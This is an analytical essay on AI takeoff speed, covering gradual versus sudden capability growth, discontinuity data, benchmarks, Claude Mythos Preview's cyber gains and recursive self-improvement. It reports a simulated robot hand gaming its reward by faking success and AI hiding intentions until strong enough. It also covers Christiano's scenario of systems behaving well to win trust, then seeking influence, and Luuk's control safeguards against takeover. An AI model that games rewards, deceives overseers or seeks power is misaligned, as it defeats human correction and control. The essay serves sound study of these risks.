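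He developed the point in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He used Yudkowsky's phrase "brain in a box" for sudden emergence, and imagined the jump taking perhaps a day or a month. In the alternative, which he calls smooth expansion, AI takes over more tasks each year, while individual systems become more general and work independently for longer. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it may have surpassed people at most tasks years earlier. Any date given for the arrival of general AI would then be rather arbitrary.

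Garfinkel thinks smooth expansion would make surprises less likely. Computers don't become 10,000 times faster overnight, whereas a mathematician might find an important proof on any day. Governments would also have time to set up institutions. He admits that this may not be enough, since governments have seen climate change coming and still not dealt with it properly. But he thinks they are much better off knowing roughly what to expect than if the climate changed overnight.

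The most useful warnings would be failures at low stakes. Garfinkel recalls a simulated robot hand that was being trained to handle an object. It learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to succeed. Trainers who see this learn that they are rewarding the appearance of success, and they can test remedies on a machine that cannot hurt anyone. Some remedies would fail on more capable systems, but Garfinkel would be surprised if all of them did. People could also use systems of intermediate capability to test and monitor later ones.

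Garfinkel's interviewer objected that a superintelligent AI might realise it should give no warning, and hide its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them. Garfinkel replied that deception is also an ability, so people should see clumsy deception well before skilful deception. His answer is good if clumsy systems try to deceive people and someone is checking. It is less reassuring if developers train away each deception they catch, because the ones they missed may remain.

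Garfinkel put the chance of a very large jump below 10%, but called the number somewhat made up. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that the world would eventually start to change radically faster. He thought that if it did, the shift had less than a 5% chance of taking two years or less.

He also said that if human labour became irrelevant within ten years, something "pretty jumpy" would have happened. Those ten years end in 2030, about the latest date that the laboratory heads were giving for general AI in early 2026. General AI could exist for a while before it made human labour irrelevant. But if those forecasts are roughly right, events will be much closer to a jump, by that standard, than he expected.

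Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is more confident. In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), he complains that people imagine the future as Hollywood does, with one new invention added to today's world. Long before any superintelligence wanted to get rid of us, he writes, there would be less intelligent and less belligerent machines, preceded by "really grumpy machines" and, before them, merely annoying ones. People would adjust both the machines and the world along the way.

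The same essay gives a reason to doubt this. Brooks describes the success of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, as an isolated event that took thirty years to prepare, but he allows that other work from the backwaters of AI research could suddenly cause another rapid step. He does not explain why such a step could not produce a dangerous system.

His point about hardware is stronger. A manufacturer of factory controllers told him it aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years. An AI would have to wait for new factories unless it could do what it wanted on existing computers.

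OpenAI adopted the gradualist argument as a policy for releasing its models. *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, explains that the company used to expect its AI to jump from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now expects the first general AI to be "just one point" in a line of steadily more useful systems. If general AI came in a jump, a laboratory could only practise for it by treating weak models as though they were dangerous, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2. The company reasons that if general AI comes gradually, the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it.

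Critics objected that OpenAI was drawing too much comfort from smooth progress. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* asks what the company means by "continuous" and calls its account of the likely pace confusing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, warns that people who refuse to respond to exponential growth "too early" will inevitably respond too late. For example, if a danger doubles every four months and a government needs a year to pass a law, the danger will be eight times as large when the law passes.

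OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, now sounds less reassuring than the company's 2025 statement. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expects capability jumps over the next few years at least as large as those of the previous three, with AI increasingly driving its own development. He describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He does not think any laboratory has solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Even if these jumps are part of gradual progress, developers may learn too slowly from one model to make the next one safe.

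### Choosing the warnings in advance

If warnings are to come first, people need some idea of what they will look like. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed a list of warning signs in a 2020 article. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints the whole article with a critic's objections between the paragraphs.

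Etzioni's canaries, or warning signs, were AI that could formulate its own learning problems, cars that drove themselves as well as people do, AI doctors that could handle the whole job, and an assistant that could hold a substantive conversation. He had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa replied, "I don't know that one." He thought AI that could not work out what "it" referred to was not close to taking over the world. If one of these advances did arrive, he thought people would have "ample time" to design robust off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

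The critic objected that anything able to do these things would already be close to general AI, which might leave little time for preparation that could take many years. Waiting for such signs would be like waiting for a local epidemic to start spreading before funding the agency that prevents pandemics. A commenter added that progress was already surprising people. On pronoun puzzles like the one about the trophy, GPT-2 had raised the best score by a language model from 63% to 71%, while people scored about 92%.

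At least one of the warning signs has since appeared. Current chatbots can solve the trophy puzzle and discuss a difficult subject at length. But nobody had agreed beforehand how to respond, so nobody was obliged to act.

A useful warning sign also has to appear early. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a more systematic way to find such signs, by asking experts which advances would matter and mapping how those advances depend on one another. The best candidates are milestones that could make many others possible, because reaching one would warn that the others may follow.

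### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

Even if a superintelligent system appeared without warning, people might still have time to stop it. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, divides a fast catastrophe into six conditions to show what else would have to happen quickly. He counts minutes to a couple of weeks as fast, and months to years as slow.

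- **T1.** A superintelligent system exists.
- **T2.** It either has the knowledge it would need for a catastrophe or lacks it.
- **T3.** If it lacks that knowledge, it gets it quickly or slowly.
- **T4.** It turns the knowledge into control, meaning the access, permissions and tools to act, quickly or slowly.
- **T5.** Enough knowledge and control together make it capable of causing the catastrophe.
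- **T6.** It misuses that capability quickly, eventually or never.

A fast catastrophe follows if the system has the knowledge or gets it quickly, then gains control quickly and misuses it quickly. T5 is nearly true by definition, and Luuk assumes fast misuse for the sake of argument, so he focuses on T3 and T4.

He thinks T3 would often be slow because a guess has to be tested before it counts as knowledge. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. A drug company may need weeks to make a new compound, months to test whether it is toxic and years for clinical trials. A superintelligence could choose better compounds, but it would still have to wait to see how they affected patients. Organisations can deliberately slow T4 by requiring a second person's approval or a physical key for critical actions.

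Luuk illustrates this with a simulation in which a system searches for discoveries among many useless ideas. At each step it tests either the best idea available, with probability *β* (his measure of intelligence), or a random one. If a fraction *r* of the ideas are productive, the chance that the next test succeeds is *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

He sets *β* at 0.9 for a superintelligent system and 0.1 for an ordinary one. If half of all ideas are good, their chances of picking a good one are 0.95 and 0.55, so the superintelligent system finds good ideas only 1.7 times as fast. If a tenth are good, it finds them 4.8 times as fast. As good ideas become very rare, its advantage approaches but never exceeds a factor of nine. Intelligence therefore helps more when a larger share of ideas are bad, but it doesn't make each test faster.

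In some of his runs, the delay mattered more than the difference in intelligence. When each test took 100 times as long, a system that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 when the tests were quick. Compulsory approvals also reduced the superintelligent system's lead over the ordinary one, from 8.6 times to 2.8 times in a digital setting, because a system that wastes little time on bad ideas spends a larger share of its time waiting for permission.

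Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration of his argument, and it should be treated only as that. The limit of nine comes from dividing 0.9 by 0.1, two values he chose. Intelligence in his model affects only which idea the system tests next. The system cannot design quicker experiments, run many at once or learn several things from one result. The model also leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone and races between developers. We therefore cannot use his numbers to estimate how fast a real superintelligence would be. Still, an experiment that takes a year would delay even a perfect reasoner if nobody could find a substitute for it.

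He makes a large exception for software, where a system can test an idea in moments and may need only stolen credentials to take control, so T3 and T4 can both be fast. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also worked through software, though the result was far short of a catastrophe. Luuk recommends "physics in the loop", which means requiring an independent physical step, such as turning a key, before a digital command can do serious harm. He recognises that companies have a commercial reason to remove such steps, because they also slow down useful work.

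Luuk argues that even if every complex system contains a flaw that a superintelligence would find, the superintelligence would also need the access to exploit it and would have to act before anyone responded. Whether it could do so depends on the system. He also warns against relying on operators to reduce a system's intelligence once it becomes dangerous. In a fast takeoff, the system would improve faster than they could reduce its intelligence, so they would need to have restricted its access beforehand.

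Breaking the scenario into steps is most useful for showing where people could delay a disaster. A slow step rules out only a fast catastrophe, because a system might take two years and still gain control. It may not need to seize control, since its owners could give it the access it needs.

### Losing control without a jump

Christiano expects a gradual takeoff and still thinks it could end badly. His 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes how people could lose control without any system making a sudden leap in ability. Companies and governments train AI to improve things they can measure, such as profits, reported crime or how satisfied people say they are. At first, improving these numbers also helps people. As the AI gets more capable, it finds ways to improve the numbers without helping anyone, such as discouraging victims from reporting crimes. People may sense that something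 is wrong, but they find it increasingly hard to work out what the systems are doing or to manage without them.

In the essay's more violent version, some systems come to seek influence for its own sake. They behave well as long as good behaviour earns them more trust and responsibility. Small failures along the way give people the warnings Garfinkel describes, but people fix the faults they can see and become more confident in systems that still have hidden ones. Then, during a war or some other crisis, many systems fail together, and people cannot recover because they depend on AI for too much.

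On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Christiano guessed that the risk of failing to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure included the chance of success, so he expected a larger loss if people failed. In a Hinton Lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

Three years of steep, unbroken progress could be enough for that warning to apply, even without a sudden jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* uses Mount Everest to illustrate that something can be gradual and continuous but still terrifying. Grace also thought AI could take over the world without a step change in anything, although she considered this less likely.

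Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion does not depend on speed either. If nobody knows how to give a superintelligent AI the goals its makers intend, they argue, a slower arrival only postpones the problem. The extra years help only if researchers use them to find a solution or governments use them to stop development. Gradualists can fairly answer that both are more likely when people have weaker systems to study and failures to point to.

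### Speed and control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more optimistic than Christiano about what people would do. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which spread through the economy over decades because organisations had to learn new ways of working. They expect people to keep AI under control with familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. They do not think this requires drastic new policies or a technical breakthrough.

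These views differ on two separate questions: whether AI would arrive suddenly, and whether people could stop it.

| | People could probably stop it | People might well fail to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden arrival** | Luuk, if a catastrophe would need slow experiments or independent approvals | Vinge; Yudkowsky in 2008; Bostrom, for a fast takeoff |
| **Gradual arrival** | Brooks; Etzioni; Narayanan and Kapoor; Garfinkel, with reservations | Christiano; Pachocki, unless development slows |

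Yudkowsky and Soares belong in both boxes on the right. Luuk would move there too for a purely digital catastrophe with no independent safeguards.

Evidence of smooth progress cannot settle the debate, as the bottom row shows, because Christiano could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about how smoothly AI will progress and still disagree about how much control people will hand over. Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses have good reason to keep control, because an unreliable system costs them money. Christiano worries about systems that look reliable by every measure a business uses. Competition makes his worry more serious, since a company that insists on checking everything may lose customers to one that doesn't. Companies that let AI agents move money or change critical software without a person's approval give up some of their ability to intervene, even if the agents improve only slowly.

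## Do AI abilities arrive in jumps?

Gradualists expect weaker systems to come before general AI. A sudden arrival would require at least one large leap in ability from one system to the next. Past technologies give a rough idea of how often such leaps happen, and several years of test results show how AI models have improved so far.

### The record of other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) gathered historical data on 38 measures of progress, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of a message across the Atlantic. For each new record, it calculated how many years early the record came compared with the earlier trend. For example, if a measure stood at 600 units, had been rising by two units a year, and reached 800 five years later, the 200-unit gain would equal 100 years of ordinary progress. Since it took five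 years, the discontinuity would be 95 years. The investigation called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the new point clearly broke with the earlier trend.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump, and just ten events caused all of these jumps. Some famous advances were not jumps. Penicillin did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of its existing trend. Chess programs never jumped ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that made deep learning famous, did not make a ten-year jump either, although the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

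The researchers treat the one-third figure as a loose upper limit because they looked for technologies that seemed likely to contain jumps. The figure also covers long stretches of history. The average trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years, and only 1.4% of new data points were such jumps.

Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, did a quicker survey of about 50 technologies and judged that 12 of them (24%) had a big discontinuity. That is lower than 32%, but his list was broader and not limited to technologies suspected of jumps. Taken at face value, his figure therefore suggests that jumps are more common across technology as a whole than AI Impacts believes. He guessed that a closer look would confirm only a third of the 12 as large and robust, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%.

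The choice of measure affects these rates as much as the choice of technologies. A critic of Sempere's list pointed out that the use of any successful new product shoots up when it replaces an old one. The amount of petroleum people burn may jump, for example, while their ability to heat their homes improves steadily. The number of jumps can also depend on how researchers draw the earlier trend. AI Impacts found 11 jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships when it assumed linear or exponential growth, and none when it fitted a curve that steepened faster.

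AI Impacts also sorted its measures by how closely they matched what people wanted from the technology. There were large jumps in 11 of the 16 measures of a single product feature, such as ship size, but in none of the six that came close to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could gin in a day. Six is a small sample, but the result fits the argument that payoffs make progress smoother, since people invest steadily in whatever they are paid to improve.

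### Emergent abilities and the scoring objection

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, argued that language models acquire some abilities abruptly, and called these abilities emergent. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, small models did no better than chance, but scores rose steeply once models passed a certain size.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that much of this abruptness came from the scoring. They found that more than nine in ten of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which marked answers as simply right or wrong. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the same family of models improved smoothly with size.

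This can happen when a task has several steps and one mistake ruins it. If the chance of getting each step right is *p*, regardless of the others, the chance of completing ten steps is *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 72% |

If a model's accuracy on each step of a task rises gradually from 80% to 99%, a test that scores only finished tasks will show the model going from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. In a 32-step task, this change happens at a higher per-step accuracy and is steeper than in a shorter task.

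The jump is partly an artefact of scoring, but it is real for anyone affected by whether the whole task succeeds. A hospital whose network is under attack cares whether the attack works, not how gradually the attacker's accuracy on each step improved.

The column for 32 steps corresponds to a real test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks in which an AI agent has to carry out a whole attack, and one of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32, in at least one of ten attempts. On another AISI network, Cooling Tower, it completed the attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed every time. The success rate there looks like a jump from zero to 30%, but AISI also records the average number of steps a model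 completes, which can show earlier models getting closer.

Repeated attempts can make models dangerous before they are reliable, so a defender who waits for reliable models will act too late. At 95% accuracy per step, a 32-step attack succeeds only 19% of the time, but an attacker who can try ten times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

The steps in a real task are not independent, and a capable agent can notice a mistake and go back. If an agent gets one step in ten wrong but learns to catch and repair half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy per step rises from 90% to 95%, and its success rate on ten-step tasks rises from 35% to 60%. One new skill can therefore produce a sudden gain on a wide range of long tasks, which supports a modest version of the missing-piece argument without assuming an unexplained threshold.

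Schaeffer's reply also leaves a practical problem. Partial credit reveals smooth progress only if somebody knows which partial successes to count. These are easy to identify in arithmetic, but nobody will be counting them for an ability that nobody has thought to test, just as a crew without Fermi's theory would not have known what to plot.

### Predicting a large model from smaller ones

If underlying abilities grow smoothly, developers should be able to forecast them, but their record is mixed. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues at New York University reviewed existing data on whether small models' scores on particular tasks predict larger models' scores. They found a predictable relationship in only 39% of cases, and small changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely. So although the scoring objection explains many apparent jumps, the next one is still not easy to foresee.

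Forecasts based on earlier models are more accurate when they combine many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that every benchmark has a floor and a ceiling. Models of different ability can all score 0% or all score 100%, and models now improve so quickly that they spend little time in between. The paper joins many benchmarks into one long scale by estimating the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together.

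The usual formula gives a model of ability *θ* a chance σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)) of correctly answering a question of difficulty *b*, where *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from zero to one. With *a* set to 1, the chance is 5% when ability is three points below the difficulty, 50% when they are equal, and 95% when ability is three points above. If a model family's ability rises at a constant rate, its chance of answering correctly will therefore stay near zero for a long time, rise quickly, and then level off near 100%.

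Many benchmarks have followed that course. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. These results show how quickly a test can go from too hard to be informative to too easy, though neither shows that the underlying ability jumped. Anyone who relies on a single test for warning may get very little notice.

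Researchers who use the longer scale find that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of ability, then checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, progress was clearly faster than a single straight line would allow. Two lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer and began to appear in 2024. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast.

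This is the clearest break in the recent record, and it resembles some of AI Impacts' historical cases. In 1987, for example, a new superconductor raised the temperature record by the equivalent of 140 years of previous progress, and the record then rose about 14 times as fast as before. A new method can produce an immediate gain and also change the pace of later progress.

But Epoch AI could not determine the curve's exact shape. Several smoothly accelerating curves fitted almost as well as the pair of lines, and companies had changed other things in the same months, such as how much computing a model could use to answer a question. The three measures that sped up also focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models to improve. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed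 no acceleration. If there was a jump, it may have been confined to the kinds of work that companies were trying to improve.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In its original study, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) timed skilled people on tasks in software and AI research, then gave the same tasks to AI models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

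*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours takes five doublings, or one every four months over the 20 months between the two reports. The pace has nearly doubled since the original study, but steady growth can explain the total increase without a single leap.

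The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same.

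Measuring AI by time horizons can also make steady progress look like a jump followed by a slowdown. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking half an hour. Beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

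Even specialists can struggle to tell a jump from noise. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who joined METR soon afterwards, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had managed about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, managed about 12. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too low and raised it to more than 100 hours.

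If the horizon doubled every 89 days, it should have grown from five hours to nine by then, so 12 hours was not far above trend. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to Cotra's first forecast and far below her second. This comparison gives no sign that Opus 4.6 began a leap, though it is imperfect because the November tasks were new and harder, and Cotra had doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to test her revised figure.

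Critics think the horizons exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons he extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was widening. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the models met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

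These results count against the idea that AI is about to suddenly surpass people at everything. They are weaker evidence that its practical effect will stay gradual. A job is a long chain of tasks, so the ten-step arithmetic suggests that AI could remain unreliable at whole jobs for years while its component skills improve, then become reliable rather quickly. Whether that happens depends on how many of the remaining failures share a cause. If poor judgement about what to check causes most of them, one improvement could fix many at once.

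### A model above the trend

The best candidate for a jump in 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into its own version of Epoch AI's index and published the result in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. Anthropic's models had been improving at a steady rate. With Mythos Preview included, recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company split the earlier trend from the recent one. The range is wide because there were few models to fit a line to. Few of the benchmarks were also hard enough to measure the new model precisely.

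Anthropic later estimated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend. That trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so this was a jump of about five months' progress. Claude Opus 4.7, which the company released shortly afterwards, was only one point above the old trend.

The lead was larger in computer security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they looked at tests of an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because the tests they used were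 too easy to show a difference.

It is harder to say whether Mythos Preview was also a leap at finding flaws. After its release, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Much of that rise may be due to spending, because Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million of free use to organisations that would look for flaws. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

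Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, call Claude Mythos Preview's advance a "step-change" in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. AISI's independent report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes it more calmly as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The two descriptions are compatible, because Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of the trend in developing attacks, but by months rather than years.

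AI Impacts counts a jump as a moderate discontinuity only if it equals at least ten years of progress, so a jump of a few months doesn't qualify. At the old rate, the length of tasks AI models could do doubled every seven months, which comes to about 17 doublings in ten years. If the best model could do one-hour tasks, the next would have to do tasks of about 145,000 hours, or some seventy years of full-time work, to count as a moderate jump. AI progress could therefore count as smooth every year and still repeatedly surprise people. For example, a company that has to fix its software before attackers get a similar model would have a serious problem if it lost seven months it had expected to have.

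Researchers disagree about whether Mythos Preview was a one-off or the start of a steeper trend. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's successor, Claude Mythos 5, was only modestly better at security tasks. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charted the company's progress, including unreleased models. The commentator dprkay replotted the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and thought the points fitted a jump at Mythos followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. Outsiders can do little more to settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

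There is little sign that any one company has pulled far ahead of the rest. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This matches Christiano's expectation that the leader's rivals would have systems nearly as good, at least among released models.

### Abilities nobody trained for

Mythos Preview may also be an example of a dangerous ability arriving by accident, as a by-product of general training. Anthropic says in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that it did not explicitly train the model to attack software. It calls the ability "a downstream consequence" of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The improvements that made the model better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

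Anthropic's account is plausible, because a program that can work out why software fails already has much of what it needs to make it fail. But outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's training to check the account. A model "not explicitly trained" for security work could still have had a good deal of relevant practice, since a company that trains a model on difficult programming problems will inevitably include some that resemble security work.

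An ability can be a by-product and still be foreseeable. AISI had been tracking AI's security skills since 2023, and Epoch AI could say, by extrapolating a trend, that Mythos Preview was seven months early. But nobody had forecast exactly which model would first be skilled enough to chain together a complete attack. By-products are most dangerous when no one is measuring them, because then there is no trend to compare a new model against.

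The history of other technologies and the recent record of AI agree most closely on where jumps occur. In other technologies, jumps were common in single features of a product and rare in measures closely tied to its purpose. AI laboratories are trying to build models that are useful across many kinds of work, and progress on broad indexes has been fast but fairly smooth, with one or two jumps equal to months of progress. The larger departures from the trend, so far as anyone can measure them, have been in narrower skills. This pattern makes an unplanned dangerous skill considerably more likely than an unplanned general AI.

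### What would settle the question

AI Impacts would expect more jumps around the arrival of general AI if recent AI had already produced a substantial jump, equal to ten years of progress, on a measure that people had been working to improve. No model described here comes close to that. But ten years of AI progress is now so much that the condition could go unmet until it was too late to be useful. A better threshold would be the time people need to respond.

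More years of smooth progress would support the gradualist view less than its proponents might hope. Suppose each new model has the same chance of being a large jump, and none of 26 models in a row, the number Fithian analysed, is one. If the chance were 11% per model, such a run would still happen about one time in twenty, so it cannot confidently rule out a chance that high. At 11%, the odds of at least one large jump in the next six models would be about even.

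Forecasts made in advance would be more informative. Before training a large model, a laboratory could publish predictions of its abilities based on smaller models, including skills the laboratory was not trying to produce. Testers could then score the individual steps and the finished tasks, using benchmarks hard enough to measure results well above the forecast. Gradualists would have much stronger evidence if such forecasts stayed accurate through a change of method as important as the arrival of reasoning models. If a model instead exceeded its forecast by several years of progress on a broad measure, that would be the best evidence yet that ordinary research can produce the kind of leap Vinge imagined.

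## Does AI research by AI have a critical point?

If AI took over the research that produces the next model, it could improve very quickly without any single model being a large leap. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this might not lead to an intelligence explosion, which Good thought would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Machines doing all the research would still run out of easy improvements, and progress could slow down. The outcome depends largely on how much each extra unit of research improves AI.

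### How the loop works

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the research feedback loop as two repeating steps. AI systems do research, which enlarges a laboratory's workforce. The larger workforce builds better AI, which enlarges the workforce again.

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100,000 copies of an AI researcher, and the copies find a way to run the same model with half the computing power. The laboratory can now run 200,000 copies on the same chips and put them to work on the next improvement. This loop can repeat as soon as the new software works, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

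The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI matched expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least several million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

The loop speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than new improvements get harder to find.

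### A simple model

Let *A* be the level of a laboratory's software, measured by how much AI work it gets from a fixed set of chips. Let *K* be the total research effort put into the software so far. The model assumes that *A* = *K*ʳ, where *r* is the return to research. If *r* is 1.2, for example, 1% more cumulative research makes the software about 1.2% better. Once AI does all the research, better software means more researchers, so *K* grows at a rate proportional to *A*.

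To double *A*, the laboratory has to multiply *K* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But each doubling also makes the workforce twice as productive, so it can do the same amount of research in half the time. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−*r*)/*r*), times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes three months, the model gives these results:

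| *r* | Research needed for each doubling | Time for each doubling | Software after one year | Software after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 times the last | 19% longer than the last | 10 times better | 40 times better |
| 1 | 2 times the last | Same as the last | 16 times better | 256 times better |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times the last | 11% shorter than the last | 31 times better | About 240,000 times better |

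Progress continues but keeps slowing if *r* is below the critical value of 1. If *r* is above 1, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so they add up to a finite total. At *r* = 1.2 the total is 3 ÷ (1 − 0.891), or about 27 months, at which point the model predicts infinitely good software. Software cannot be infinitely good, so something the model leaves out would have to limit progress before then.

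Crossing the critical value of *r* = 1 does not by itself cause a jump within days. At *r* = 1.01, the model takes about 37 years to reach its limit. Values slightly below 1 are not much safer than values slightly above it. Even at *r* = 0.8, the software would be 40 times better after two years.

The early stages would also be hard to tell apart. After a year, the software would be 10 times better at *r* = 0.8 and 31 times better at *r* = 1.2. That is a large difference, but published estimates of how fast AI software has been improving already range from about three to ten times a year, so researchers would struggle to detect a modest change in the rate.

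### What would make it faster

All the times in the model are proportional to the time the first doubling takes. For the model to reach its limit in a week at *r* = 1.2, the first doubling would have to take about 18 hours.

Automation might shorten that first doubling. If a laboratory replaced thousands of people with millions of AI researchers and research effort became ten times as large overnight, the first doubling would take nine days instead of three months. The limit would then arrive in less than three months. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the AI researchers would often duplicate one another's work or wait for the same result. Duplication would also weaken every later round of the loop.

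A higher *r* also has a strong effect. With the same three-month start, the model reaches its limit in about 11 months at *r* = 1.9. More chips would help in any case, and a company whose AI earned more money could buy them, but this loop would be slower than the software one because it requires building chip factories and power stations.

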